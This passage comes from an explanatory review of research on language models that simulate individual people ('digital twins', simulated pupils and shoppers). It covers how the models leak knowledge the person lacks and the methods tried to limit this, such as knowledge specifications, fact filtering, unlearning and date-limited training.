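Hyper-rational twins should also lack well-known human biases, and sometimes they did. One study tested the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. The researchers wrote new descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans so the model could not have seen them in training. The effect appeared among the 501 people but not among their twins.

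The same study tested for the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose the middle option. Neither the twins nor their people showed it overall, though people who took longer over their choices did. Peng and colleagues count the twins' result as further evidence of hyper-rationality, but it doesn't differ from the overall result for the people.

In other studies the twins were more biased than people. A famous experiment from 2003 found that more people agree to be organ donors when they are donors by default and must opt out. When the researchers repeated it word for word with 600 people, the default had no clear effect on them but a strong effect on their twins. Among those who were donors by default, 61% of people and 88% of twins chose to remain donors. But when the choice was between a green electricity supplier and a cheaper one, people tended to stay with the default supplier,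 while the default had no clear effect on twins.

The likely reason is that the model had read about the organ donation experiment. Its training text must contain many descriptions of the experiment and its result, so the twins acted as people do in the published accounts. The researchers had changed the company names in the electricity scenario, which may have made it harder for the model to recognise. Two scenarios can't show whether this explanation is right, because they differ in subject as well as in how well known they are. But a study of misinformation is consistent with it. Earlier research had found that asking people to think about accuracy made them less inclined to share false headlines than true ones. In the misinformation study, which used new headlines about entertaining subjects, asking had this effect on the twins of 1,003 people but not on the people themselves.

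This is a less obvious kind of knowledge leakage. Ana doesn't know what psychologists have found about people like her, and their findings don't cause her behavior. A twin that relies on published findings can appear to have human weaknesses and still be wrong about hers. Researchers who check their twins against classic experiments may be especially likely to overlook this problem, because those experiments are the ones covered most in the model's training data.

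### What people know and their twins do not

The twins also lacked facts that their people knew. Nearly all the twins said that their father had finished high school and gone no further. The real fathers ranged from early school leavers to holders of postgraduate degrees, and the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.13. About half the twins of TikTok users said that they never used TikTok, while the users themselves most often said that they used it a few hours a month or a few hours a week. In a study of luxury clothing, 54% of people said that they owned luxury products, compared with 26% of twins.

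The twins had to answer every question, so they filled these gaps with plausible guesses that looked no different from facts on record.

The study of quantitative intuition shows that a twin's accuracy depends on what the record covers. Participants described themselves and how their current or former employer used data and judgement. The correlation between people and twins was about 0.5 for the questions about themselves, but only 0.20 to 0.25 for the questions about the employer. The researchers attributed this gap to the original survey, which had asked people about themselves but not about where they worked.

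Peng and colleagues found that their twins are poor copies of people, and suggest that the twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers. But an adviser that guessed at facts about a client without saying so could do some harm, so a twin used this way would need to distinguish what it has on record from what it has guessed.

### Whether newer models and other methods help

The main results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and two versions of Google's Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro. None was significantly better overall. Training GPT-4.1 further on the panel's answers didn't help, and neither did switching to Centaur, which other researchers had trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments. Replacing the full record with a summary a tenth as long made almost no difference. The best version was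 GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which raised the average correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and the accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752.

These comparisons combine all the outcomes, so they don't show whether any of the models was better at reproducing the gaps in people's knowledge. There is little reason to expect a more capable model to do better on that without special effort, because it would know at least as many definitions as GPT-4.1, which got three out of 2,400 wrong.

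The records are part of the difficulty. To see how much people's earlier answers could reveal, the researchers trained an ordinary statistical model on them separately for each outcome. Unlike the twins, this model was also trained on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with data from 650 participants, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with people's answers. The twins did as well as the model did when it was trained on about 180 participants. A larger sample might have improved the model's predictions, since 650 people are not many when each has given some 500 answers. But a record of someone's personality, reasoning and tastes probably contains few clues to whether they know what a concession recovery fee is.

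Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Peng and colleagues think it more likely that this is because such people are better represented in the text the models learned from. The twins' extra knowledge could also cause some of the difference, since a well-informed person knows more of what the twin knows, but the pattern covers every kind of question, not just those that depend on knowledge. One could test the two explanations by comparing twins' errors on factual questions with their errors on matters of taste at each level of education.

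Common sense may not be enough to correct for a twin's extra knowledge. The researchers described five of their experiments to 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, and asked them to predict how the average person and the average twin would react. The real effect on people fell within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five experiments, but the real effect on twins fell outside it in three.

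## Can a model be told not to use what it knows?

In the fees study, the twins that recognised nearly every surcharge were told only in general terms to allow for human limits. Someone building Ana's twin could be more specific and write in the prompt that Ana doesn't know the two painkillers contain the same ingredient. This works only if the fact stops influencing the twin's answers and the twin then chooses as someone unaware of it would. Researchers have found failures at both steps, although some newer models do better.

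### How to detect knowledge in a rating

Lee and colleagues tried to measure knowledge leakage in ratings, which have no right answer. If a persona who has never heard of a supplement rates it 5 out of 7, the rating alone doesn't show whether the model used facts about the supplement. Asking the persona whether it has heard of the supplement helps little, because the same model produces that answer and may answer no just to follow instructions.

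They therefore compared each rating with a rating of something that doesn't exist. They collected obscure but real names from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. One person classed each item as favourable or unfavourable based on its documented record. For each real name, the researchers then generated similar-looking invented names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a plant fibre sold as a supplement, with the invented "Psyllyer humb". Psychologists do something similar when they add made-up terms to a knowledge test to see who claims to know them.

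An invented name is useful only if the models have no information about it. The researchers generated 1,158 such names and threw out the 697 that at least one model in the study labelled as familiar. They formed 178 pairs from the rest, 88 with a favourable real item and 90 with an unfavourable one.

The models then rated both members of each pair from 1 to 7 while playing people who knew little about the subject. The measure is a subtraction:

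gap = rating of the real item − rating of the invented item

If a persona tends to rate everything generously, both ratings rise and the gap between them stays the same. If the two names are equally appealing, any gap suggests that the model is using something it learned about the real item.

The researchers established the persona's ignorance in three ways. In the main version, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. In the other two, the researchers asked the model whether the persona knew the item, either before or after the model rated it, and kept only the ratings where the model answered no. Including runs with expert personas and with no persona, the experiment had 145,560 trials on five models (three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash).

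### Denying knowledge while using it

In a separate check, two of the models each answered 96 questions about whether the persona knew a real item, after reading in the prompt that it didn't. Neither model ever answered that the persona knew the item so, judging by these answers alone, the instruction worked every time.

But with the same statement in the prompt, the models rated favourable real items 0.324 points higher on average than their invented counterparts, with a 95% interval from 0.243 to 0.407. Of the 88 favourable items, 72 scored above their counterparts, so a few unusual items can't account for the gap. It appeared in all five models, from 0.188 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the versions that relied on the persona's own denial, the gap was 0.391 when the question about knowledge came before the rating and 0.467 when it came after.

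So a builder can't check Ana's twin by asking it whether Ana has heard of a product. The twin may correctly answer no and still rate the product higher because of what the model learned in training.

### Why the unfavourable items seemed unaffected

For items with a bad record, the average gap was only 0.077, with an interval from −0.057 to 0.204 that includes zero. But this doesn't show that only good news leaks, because when Lee and colleagues split the items by subject, they found two effects in opposite directions.

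Some questions were directly about the documented problem. For household chemicals, the persona rated how safe the item was to use around the home. Household chemicals and food additives together scored 0.359 points below their invented counterparts, as one would expect if the model's information about hazards had leaked into the ratings. Other questions were less direct, such as how likely the persona was to buy from a company. On these, brands and civic organisations with bad records scored 0.438 points above their invented counterparts, possibly because even a company with a poor record seems like a better place to shop than one that doesn't exist.

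The two groups had 32 pairs each. The other 26 pairs, from skincare and supplements, had an average gap of about 0.17, so the overall average is

(32 × −0.359 + 32 × 0.438 + 26 × 0.17) / 90 ≈ 0.08

Lee and colleagues separate two possible influences on the ratings. Familiarity, the sense that a name belongs to something real, should raise the ratings of good and bad items alike. Content, what the model has learned about the item, should raise the ratings of good items and lower those of bad ones. Let *f* be the gap for favourable items and *u* the gap for unfavourable ones. If familiarity adds the same amount to both, and good and bad content have effects of equal size, then

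familiarity = (f + u) / 2

content = (f − u) / 2

| Area | Gap for favourable items | Gap for unfavourable items | Familiarity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | 0.425 |
| Food additives | 0.505 | −0.153 | 0.176 | 0.329 |
| Skincare | 0.315 | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.077 |
| Supplements | 0.328 | 0.184 | 0.256 | 0.072 |
| Brands | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.568 | −0.063 |
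| Civic organisations | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.148 | −0.096 |

Content seems to matter most for household chemicals, and familiarity most for brands. The negative familiarity figure for household chemicals is odd, because it would mean that a chemical seems worse for being real. The figure could be due to chance, or a hazard may lower a rating more than a good record raises it, in which case the assumption of equal effects is wrong.

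Lee and colleagues divided the questions into direct and indirect ones only after seeing that the average was near zero, and the two groups also contain different kinds of items. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the wording of the question reversed the effect. Researchers could test this by asking both kinds of question about the same items. Even so, a company that validates its simulated customers by averaging over a whole questionnaire could miss leakage that raises some answers and lowers others.

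### How serious the leak is

Lee and colleagues didn't test the pairs on people. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", if only because they recognize the word "husk". If such people showed the same gap of 0.324, the models would be simulating them correctly. The experiment shows that the models treated real and invented items differently when told that both were unknown, but it can't show whether their ratings were too high or too low for someone who didn't know either item.

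The names themselves also affect the ratings. Without a persona, the models rated invented names that imitate those of favourable items 0.791 points higher than ones that imitate those of unfavourable items, although none of the invented names refers to anything. The imitations evidently kept something pleasant or unpleasant from the originals. If a real name has more of this quality than its imitation, part of the gap comes from how the name sounds.

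It would also help if another group repeated the work, since all five researchers work at one company, Dalpha, and tested models from only two providers.

The effect is small beside what the models do when they are free to use their knowledge. Playing an expert, every model rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. For favourable items, the average ratings in the version that asked about knowledge afterwards allow a closer comparison. The low-knowledge personas gave the invented items 3.37 and the real ones 3.89, and the experts gave the real ones 5.51. By this measure, the low-knowledge personas moved about a quarter of the way from the rating of an invented item to an expert's rating:

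(3.89 − 3.37) / (5.51 − 3.37) ≈ 0.24

Even that average is probably too high for a persona the prompt describes as ignorant of the item, because it includes some cases where the persona claimed to know the item. The prompts suppressed most of the model's knowledge.

A small difference in ratings can still affect a close choice. With the explicit statement of ignorance, a favourable real item beat its counterpart more often than it lost, by 17.6 percentage points, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Suppose a simulated shopper always buys the higher-rated item and tosses a coin when the ratings tie. She would buy the real item 50 + 17.6/2 = 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a shopper with no preference. This could make a sales forecast for an obscure brand noticeably too high, but it would not change the choice of a shopper with a strong reason to buy something else.

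### Simulated pupils who stop making mistakes

A model has a harder task when it must keep using a wrong method. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* examines simulated pupils that teachers practise with. One of them, Raphael, doesn't understand borrowing in subtraction, so in each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger. He works out 325 − 74 as 351. If a teacher then asks how many apples remain when someone takes 30 from 325, Raphael should answer 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295.

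The researchers analysed 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, with 3,339 utterances by the pupils. The pupils were adding in first grade, subtracting in third grade or identifying a mystery substance in fifth-grade science. Human reviewers had marked 488 of the answers as breaking the pupil's profile. The researchers call it competence leakage when a pupil shows ability beyond its profile. They distinguish two forms: using knowledge or a method that the pupil shouldn't have, and noticing a mistake or learning from the teacher when the profile rules this out.

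| Task | Violations that showed too much knowledge | Violations that showed too much self-awareness or learning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery substance | 55.4% | 10.7% |

In some violations, the model showed too little competence rather than too much. For example, a pupil using Raphael's method should answer 150 when asked to take 70 from 120, but the model replied that it didn't know. Competence leakage accounted for at most 44% of the violations in the addition task, so the general claim that simulated pupils err mostly by being too competent fits the other two tasks better.

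These percentages don't measure how often a simulated pupil will slip, because the researchers chose only conversations that contained at least one violation. To test how easily the slips happened again, they took cases of competence leakage from the subtraction and science tasks and put the same teacher's question to five model configurations, three times each. They asked it alone, with the earlier conversation pasted into the instructions, with that conversation replayed turn by turn, or after a new conversation in which the tested model gave its own replies.

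GPT-5.3 Chat, which had produced the original slips, broke the profile again in 61.7% of the subtraction trials when it received the question alone. With the earlier conversation, the figure rose to 90.0% in the pasted version, 88.3% in the replayed version and 70.0% in the new conversation. In the science task, it rose from 21.6% to between 33.3% and 47.1%. The increase is not surprising in a model that first made these mistakes during conversations, but most of the other configurations followed a similar pattern, and none of them had produced the original slips.

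More capable models generally broke the profile less often, but making a model reason for longer didn't consistently help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on isolated questions and slightly worse in conversations. Other language models judged most of the answers. When people reviewed about 200 answers on which at least three of the four model judges agreed, they reached the same verdict 81% of the time, so small differences between configurations may mean little.

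The conversations suggest that testing Ana's twin one question at a time isn't enough. The twin might show no knowledge of ingredients when asked about them once, but some after several questions about headaches, prices and tablets.

Kang and colleagues also think wrong methods are hard for models to imitate, but they note that models without chat training can reproduce false facts and faulty methods typical of real people. They are working on a way to use a second model to check what the first should know, instead of relying on instructions alone.

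### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

Lee and colleagues tested items that a persona had never heard of. Ana has heard of the store's painkiller but lacks only one fact about it. Even if her twin correctly reports that she lacks this fact, it must still infer that she will therefore buy the brand.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these steps separately. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Each story is two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

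The story never states that Mary can't see the mould, so the model has to infer this from the can being closed. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and misleading labels. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept 1,147 of 3,600 after three people had checked each one and agreed on what the character would do with and without the information.

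| Model | Correct on what the person is aware of | Correct on what the person will do | Correct on whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so it usually condemned people for ignoring facts they couldn't have known. GPT-5 was wrong about awareness in 1.5% of the stories and about the next action in 35.6%, so in at least 34% of the stories it correctly identified what the person was aware of but predicted the wrong action. Similarly, a twin could report that Ana doesn't know the ingredients and still predict that she will buy the store version.

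The first three models in the table date from 2024 and the last two from 2025. GPT-5 predicted actions less accurately than the older o1-preview, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) says the test shows that leading models fall below 50% on predicting actions, which is true of GPT-4o but not of the other four. According to *DialToM* (2026), the same gap appeared on another benchmark, RecToM, where leading models could track what people think but failed to use this when predicting what they would do.

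### Which instructions help

Gu and colleagues tried three kinds of help on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. General advice to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting actions fell from 49.5% to 47.3%, and Claude's rose from 67.0% to 68.9%.

Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 62.8% but slightly lowered Llama's. More reasoning doesn't help if the model reasons from its own information throughout. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and keep away, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

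Showing the model its own answer to the question about awareness before it predicted the action helped most. Claude's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, Llama's from 58.2% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. On whether the action was reasonable, Claude improved from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% and Llama 25.8%.

A builder should therefore tell the twin that Ana doesn't know the painkillers share an ingredient, because an instruction to "account for Ana's limitations" leaves the twin too much to work out. But the builder can give this reminder only after learning that Ana lacks the fact and recognising that it matters to her purchase. The reminder may also correct a choice between two clearly different actions but leave a small bias in a rating, like the one Lee and colleagues measured.

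### When models don't act on their own beliefs

The gap may not be specific to understanding other people. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that models also often fail to act on their own estimates. In the paper's simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and the model's points depend on both choices. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model must infer from earlier rounds.

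Suppose that A earns the model 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 if not, while B earns 4 if the opponent plays A and 6 if not. If the model's probability that the opponent will play A is 0.7, A earns an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points, and B earns 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. A has the higher average whenever that probability is above 0.5, so the model should play A.

The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) just before each move and trained a simple statistical model to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from it. They calculated that choosing the best move for that estimate would have earned more points than the language model's actual play in about 95% of games. The same pattern held for the estimates the language models stated in words.

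Llama's play was only about a third of the way from random to perfect. One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the better move, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it was much less decisive when B was better. Putting the estimate into the prompt partly corrected this bias and strongly affected the models' moves, but didn't reliably earn them more points. Writing Ana's beliefs into a prompt may likewise change her twin's choice without making it match the one she would make.

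Newer models do better in the simplest games. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best move given its own stated estimate would have earned more than the move it made in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they moved, mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

This is only indirect evidence about twins, because the models were trying to win with their own estimates and didn't have to adopt anyone else's. Better reasoning could widen the difference between a twin and its person. A model that gets better at acting on what it knows will buy the store version more reliably unless it reasons from Ana's beliefs.

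### Models that keep a character's secrets

Results are more encouraging in role-play, where the prompt can specify exactly what a character perceives. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model that has read a remark can speak for a character who couldn't hear it or doesn't know the language. In one scene, a companion asks the character what some people were saying in Spanish. The model understands the Spanish but the character doesn't, so the character's reply shouldn't reveal that they were talking about a mirror in a warehouse.

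In most of their replies, the 11 open models used information that their character couldn't have, even though most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. They did worse with remarks the character hadn't heard than with remarks in a language the character didn't know. But most of the six proprietary models avoided using what the character couldn't perceive and still used the information the character was allowed to have. So a capable model can withhold specific information when the prompt makes clear what the character doesn't know.

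Ana's ignorance is harder to specify. The game that runs a scene can record who was in the room and which languages they speak, but nobody has a record of everything Ana doesn't know about painkillers. The model also learned most of these facts in training, not from the prompt, so the builder would have to think of each one to rule it out.

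## How can a model be given a person's beliefs and gaps in knowledge?

A builder could list what Ana knows about painkillers and tell her twin to use nothing else. That list would be much shorter than a list of everything she doesn't know, which nobody could complete. Researchers who simulate pupils have already worked out what such a list should contain. Getting a model to keep to the list is harder, so other researchers have tried to remove knowledge from the model or prevent that knowledge from affecting its answer.

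### Writing down what the person knows

Yuan and colleagues want every simulated student to come with an "epistemic state specification". This is a written statement of what the student can use at a given moment (facts, methods and resources such as a textbook), what causes the student's systematic mistakes, and how either of these changes with teaching. If Ana's doubts about the store version came from a false belief, a specification for her purchase might look like this:

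| Part of the specification | Entry for Ana |
|---|---|
| What she can use | Both prices, the brand's advertising, her own experience of the brand |
| How she decides | Weighs price against relief without reading the ingredients |
| What causes her mistakes | Thinks that cheap medicines contain less of the drug |
| What would change her mind | A pharmacist's advice, but not the words on the packet |

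Yuan and colleagues grade these specifications from E0 to E4. At E0, the builder has specified nothing. At E1, the student has a fixed set of knowledge or errors, and at E2 this set changes with the student's place in the curriculum. At E3, stable misconceptions cause the errors. At E4, the builder has fitted the student's knowledge, and the way it changes, to records of real learners. The twins in the fees study were probably close to E0, because they had only a general instruction to allow for human limits. Ana's twin would be at about E3, and reaching E4 would require data on how she responds to pharmacists and packets.

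Yuan and colleagues did not test any part of this proposal, and they warn that prompts may be too fragile to enforce the limits a builder writes down.

*AdaTutor* (2026) describes a working system that simulates pupils using a record of what each one knows and misunderstands. A pupil's record might mark addition as mastered but include the mistaken belief that "twice as many" means "two more". After a tutor gives feedback, one call to a language model updates the record, and a second call uses it to write the pupil's answer. Because the record is separate from the conversation, a builder can read and correct it. If a twin had such a record, its builder could see what the twin was supposed to believe before it made a choice.

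Giving a model only a person's wrong answer isn't enough to make it keep the false belief behind it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven open models a pupil's wrong answer to a maths problem without the misconception that led to it. With the basic prompt, when a teacher said only that the answer was wrong, the models switched to the right one 51% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. Having the models explain the wrong answer first didn't help. The stronger ones often explained the misconception convincingly and then dropped it. Fine-tuning on examples of pupils who kept their mistakes until a teacher addressed the cause worked much better. The experiment doesn't show whether stating the misconception in the prompt would also have worked, but it suggests that a model may need training to keep a false belief.

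### Limiting what the model can use

A builder can also remove information before the model answers. Balog and Bakken (2026) tried this on reading tests in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, using 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They set aside half the classes to measure how much real groups of pupils differ. Pupils in the other half answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six models were given the same texts and questions and told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly", and they scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

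The remedy is to have the model read the text and write down at most four facts. Software then removes the text, and the model answers every question from those facts alone. Balog and Bakken chose four because psychologists estimate that an adult's working memory holds about that many items, rather than adjusting the number to fit the pupils' scores. In a second version, which imitates a pupil who scans the text for an answer, the model sees the question first but may keep only two facts.

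| | Difference from pupils' average score | Correlation with how hard pupils found each question |
|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 0.026 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Models with the instruction only | 0.269 to 0.298 | 0.241 to 0.326 |
| Models with four facts | 0.031 to 0.129 | 0.224 to 0.377 |
| Models with two facts chosen for the question | 0.226 to 0.281 | 0.285 to 0.455 |

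With four facts, the models lost between 54% and 89% of their excess score, and the spread of their scores became much more like the pupils'. They therefore made roughly as many mistakes as the pupils, but largely on different questions. Every model with four facts did worse than random guessing at matching which questions pupils found hard. Guessing probably does fairly well on this measure because it fails most often on questions with several boxes to tick, which pupils also find hard.

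In another test, keeping facts at random worked about as well in two of the models as keeping those the model rated most important, so the improvement came mainly from having less information. A real child, however, misses particular things, perhaps because a word is unfamiliar or a paragraph is dull. Balog and Bakken accept that their method limits how much a reader retains but does not reproduce how a child reads. They aim to match a population of pupils rather than any one pupil.

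The method also works only if the answers are in text that software can delete. The fact about Ana's painkillers is in the model's weights, so deleting text from the prompt would not remove it. The two stages could still help reproduce what Ana notices while shopping. If a product page lists fifty details and she usually notices two, her twin could decide using only those two, provided the builder knew which they were.

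### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The aim is to achieve this without retraining the model from scratch.

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to make a model simulate a novice programmer. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python and picked 16 concepts for a small open model, Mistral 7B, to forget. For each question in the forgetting set, they replaced the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model on those. They also trained it on other questions to preserve its other abilities.

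The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. This fell to about 75% after unlearning with 10% of the questions on the chosen concepts, and to below 50% with 40% or more. A builder can therefore set roughly how much a simulated novice gets wrong, which a prompt doesn't reliably allow. Song and colleagues also state that their novices are more realistic than prompted ones, but they compared them only with the original model and left the comparison with prompting to future work.

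They then tried to restore the knowledge, either by training the model on the forgotten questions and their correct answers or by having a second model coach it. Both methods recovered part of the lost accuracy. This doesn't show whether the knowledge was lost or only hidden, because a model that had lost it could have relearned it from the same training or coaching. Song and colleagues describe the knowledge as suppressed rather than erased.

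A more telling test is to retrain a model on some of the forgotten material and see whether the rest comes back. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that retraining on part of the forgotten data can restore most of the supposedly removed knowledge, which means the weights still contained it. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that fine-tuning may change only how a model retrieves a fact, so a reworded question can still elicit it.

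Ana's twin can keep the fact as long as it never affects what the twin buys. But a shopping task can draw on the same fact as a quiz question in different words, so a model could fail a quiz about active ingredients and still favour the store version when someone asks which box is better value. Even a twin that had lost the fact about these two boxes might work it out from the general rules on generic medicines, so the builder would have to remove those rules too. Since other people lack different facts, each twin would need its own round of training.

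Training on wrong answers also teaches the model false beliefs. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the model explained that a Python keyword hides error messages from attackers, when its purpose is to show which error caused another. Someone who had never seen the keyword would more likely guess or say they didn't know. If Ana hasn't thought about ingredients, a twin trained to believe that the store version contains a different drug would be wrong about her in a new way. It might keep refusing the store version after she had read the packet and switched.

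### Using a second model as a filter

Another option is to leave the first model unchanged and check what it writes. Kang and colleagues built a simple version of this, which they call a tandem model. A base model, which hasn't had the extra training that produces a chat assistant, writes several possible replies. A chat model then picks one but can't rewrite it. The base model's replies vary as real speech does, and the chat model's choices keep the conversation on track.

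In one test, the researchers labelled what each speaker was doing at every turn of a booking conversation, such as asking for something or giving information. They compared sequences of three such moves in real and simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 (an identical mix) to 1 (no overlap). The tandem scored 0.280, while the larger models working alone scored between 0.321 and 0.389, which is evidence that the tandem's conversations were more natural. The team did not test whether a simulated speaker knew only what the real one knew.

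The part that concerns knowledge is still a proposal, which Kang and colleagues say they are exploring. The supervising model would estimate the probability that someone with a given background knows a fact, and with that probability would accept an answer that uses it. Otherwise it would prompt the base model to try again without using the fact. Instructions of this sort often fail, although the supervisor could check the second answer too.

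Suppose that the supervisor puts the chance of someone like Ana knowing the ingredients at 0.3, and that 30% of such shoppers do know them. The filter would then give the right share of twins the fact, but often not the right twins. If *q* is the probability of knowing, the chance that a twin and its person differ is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Withholding the fact from every twin would be wrong for only 30% of people, so it would work better than the random filter for predicting each shopper separately. The random filter would work better for a company forecasting total sales. It would also need to make the same decision about Ana's twin on every run. Otherwise, the twin would know the ingredients on some shopping trips and have forgotten them on others.

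Both uses need an accurate probability. Survey data could supply one, such as Bronnenberg and colleagues' data on who could name painkillers' active ingredients. Without such data, the supervisor's estimate would be another unchecked model output.

### Training only on text up to a date

A model can't leak a fact that it had no way to learn. Researchers can come close to guaranteeing that a model knows nothing about events after a certain date by training it only on earlier text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so a researcher testing a financial forecast can use one with no information about what happened next. The Ranke-4B models stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, trained on text from before 1931, that anyone can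 question about the world as it seemed then.

Keeping later knowledge out is still difficult. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They removed modern library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books. They taught the model to follow instructions with answers made almost entirely from words in the old documents, because answers written freely by a modern model would have brought in modern language and ideas.

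They then asked it about 1,744 historical events. The version with the most instruction training gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of the events up to its cutoff, and for 0.1% of later ones. The second figure is weak evidence that the model lacks later knowledge, since a model that recalls so little from before its cutoff would rarely reveal later facts even if it had read about them. The chat version of talkie, which is almost twice as large, recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues note that it also correctly named the American president of 1936. They traced one of TypewriterLM's own leaks, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a journal that began before 1913. The library's records gave the journal's starting year, so later volumes passed the filter.

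The scarcity of old text also makes these models weak. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, compared with 65.9% for a modern model just over half its size. Part of that gap comes from the test's modern wording. When the researchers rewrote scenes in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40% and the modern model's fell to 54%.

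A training cutoff also does little to match a model's knowledge to any one person's. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and no reader in 1913 had read them all. A farmer and a banker of that year would have been ignorant of different things, but the same cutoff applies to both. Luo and colleagues say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, by members of the Zurich team behind Ranke-4B, describes the aim as reconstructing "historical belief spaces", which belong to a period rather than a person.

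Training a model only on text from before the election would suit a simulation of how someone voted in 2016, because neither the voter nor the people who wrote the text could have known who won. It doesn't help with Ana's painkillers, because people wrote about active ingredients long before her headache and she hasn't read what they wrote. A cutoff early enough to exclude that writing might also exclude any mention of the tablets.

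### Adding facts that only the person has

Removing knowledge from Ana's twin doesn't give it any more information about Ana. It still has no record of the day the coating on the store version upset her stomach, or of the full box in her sister's kitchen.

Putting more of a person's history in the prompt has helped only modestly so far. In Peng and colleagues' mega-study, a twin given hundreds of a person's answers was hardly more accurate than one given a few demographic facts, though the extra answers did help to rank people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* used the same panel to predict 88 answers from 500 others, and also concludes that covering more of a person's life doesn't by itself make a twin faithful.

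Instead, it proposes a method that learns which earlier answers matter for a given kind of question, in which contexts and in which direction. No tested method that read a person's full transcript did detectably better. A builder may therefore lose little by giving the twin only the relevant evidence, and can then see what a prediction is based on. If Ana's twin bought the store version, the builder could check whether the prediction was based partly on her bad reaction.

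But selection can't help if nobody recorded the reaction. The mega-study's twins did worse on questions about people's employers, which the original survey hadn't covered, than on questions about the people themselves. This suggests that missing facts may matter, but it isn't a clean test of the effect of adding them.

The record also lacks the person's beliefs about the options. Manski found that people will readily state probabilities, so a builder could ask Ana how likely she thinks each painkiller is to work and add her answers to her twin's specification. Neither the mega-study nor the 2026 comparison tested this by giving only some twins their people's beliefs about the options. In the investor survey described earlier, portfolios followed expectations only weakly, which suggests that adding beliefs would help, but by less than one might hope. A twin given an investor's exact beliefs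 would still trade too boldly unless it also had evidence of how weakly the investor acted on them.

A twin may also give too much weight to a private fact. Kang and colleagues gave simulated travellers a list of private preferences, such as outdoor seating because of COVID, and had them plan a trip with an assistant. When the assistant opened by asking how they were, a real person and a base model said they were fine, but a chat model added an immediate request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, chat models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people, partly because the chat models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to count. The experiment measured conversation rather than choices, but a twin that has just read about Ana's stomach might similarly base purchases on it when she wouldn't have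 thought about it.

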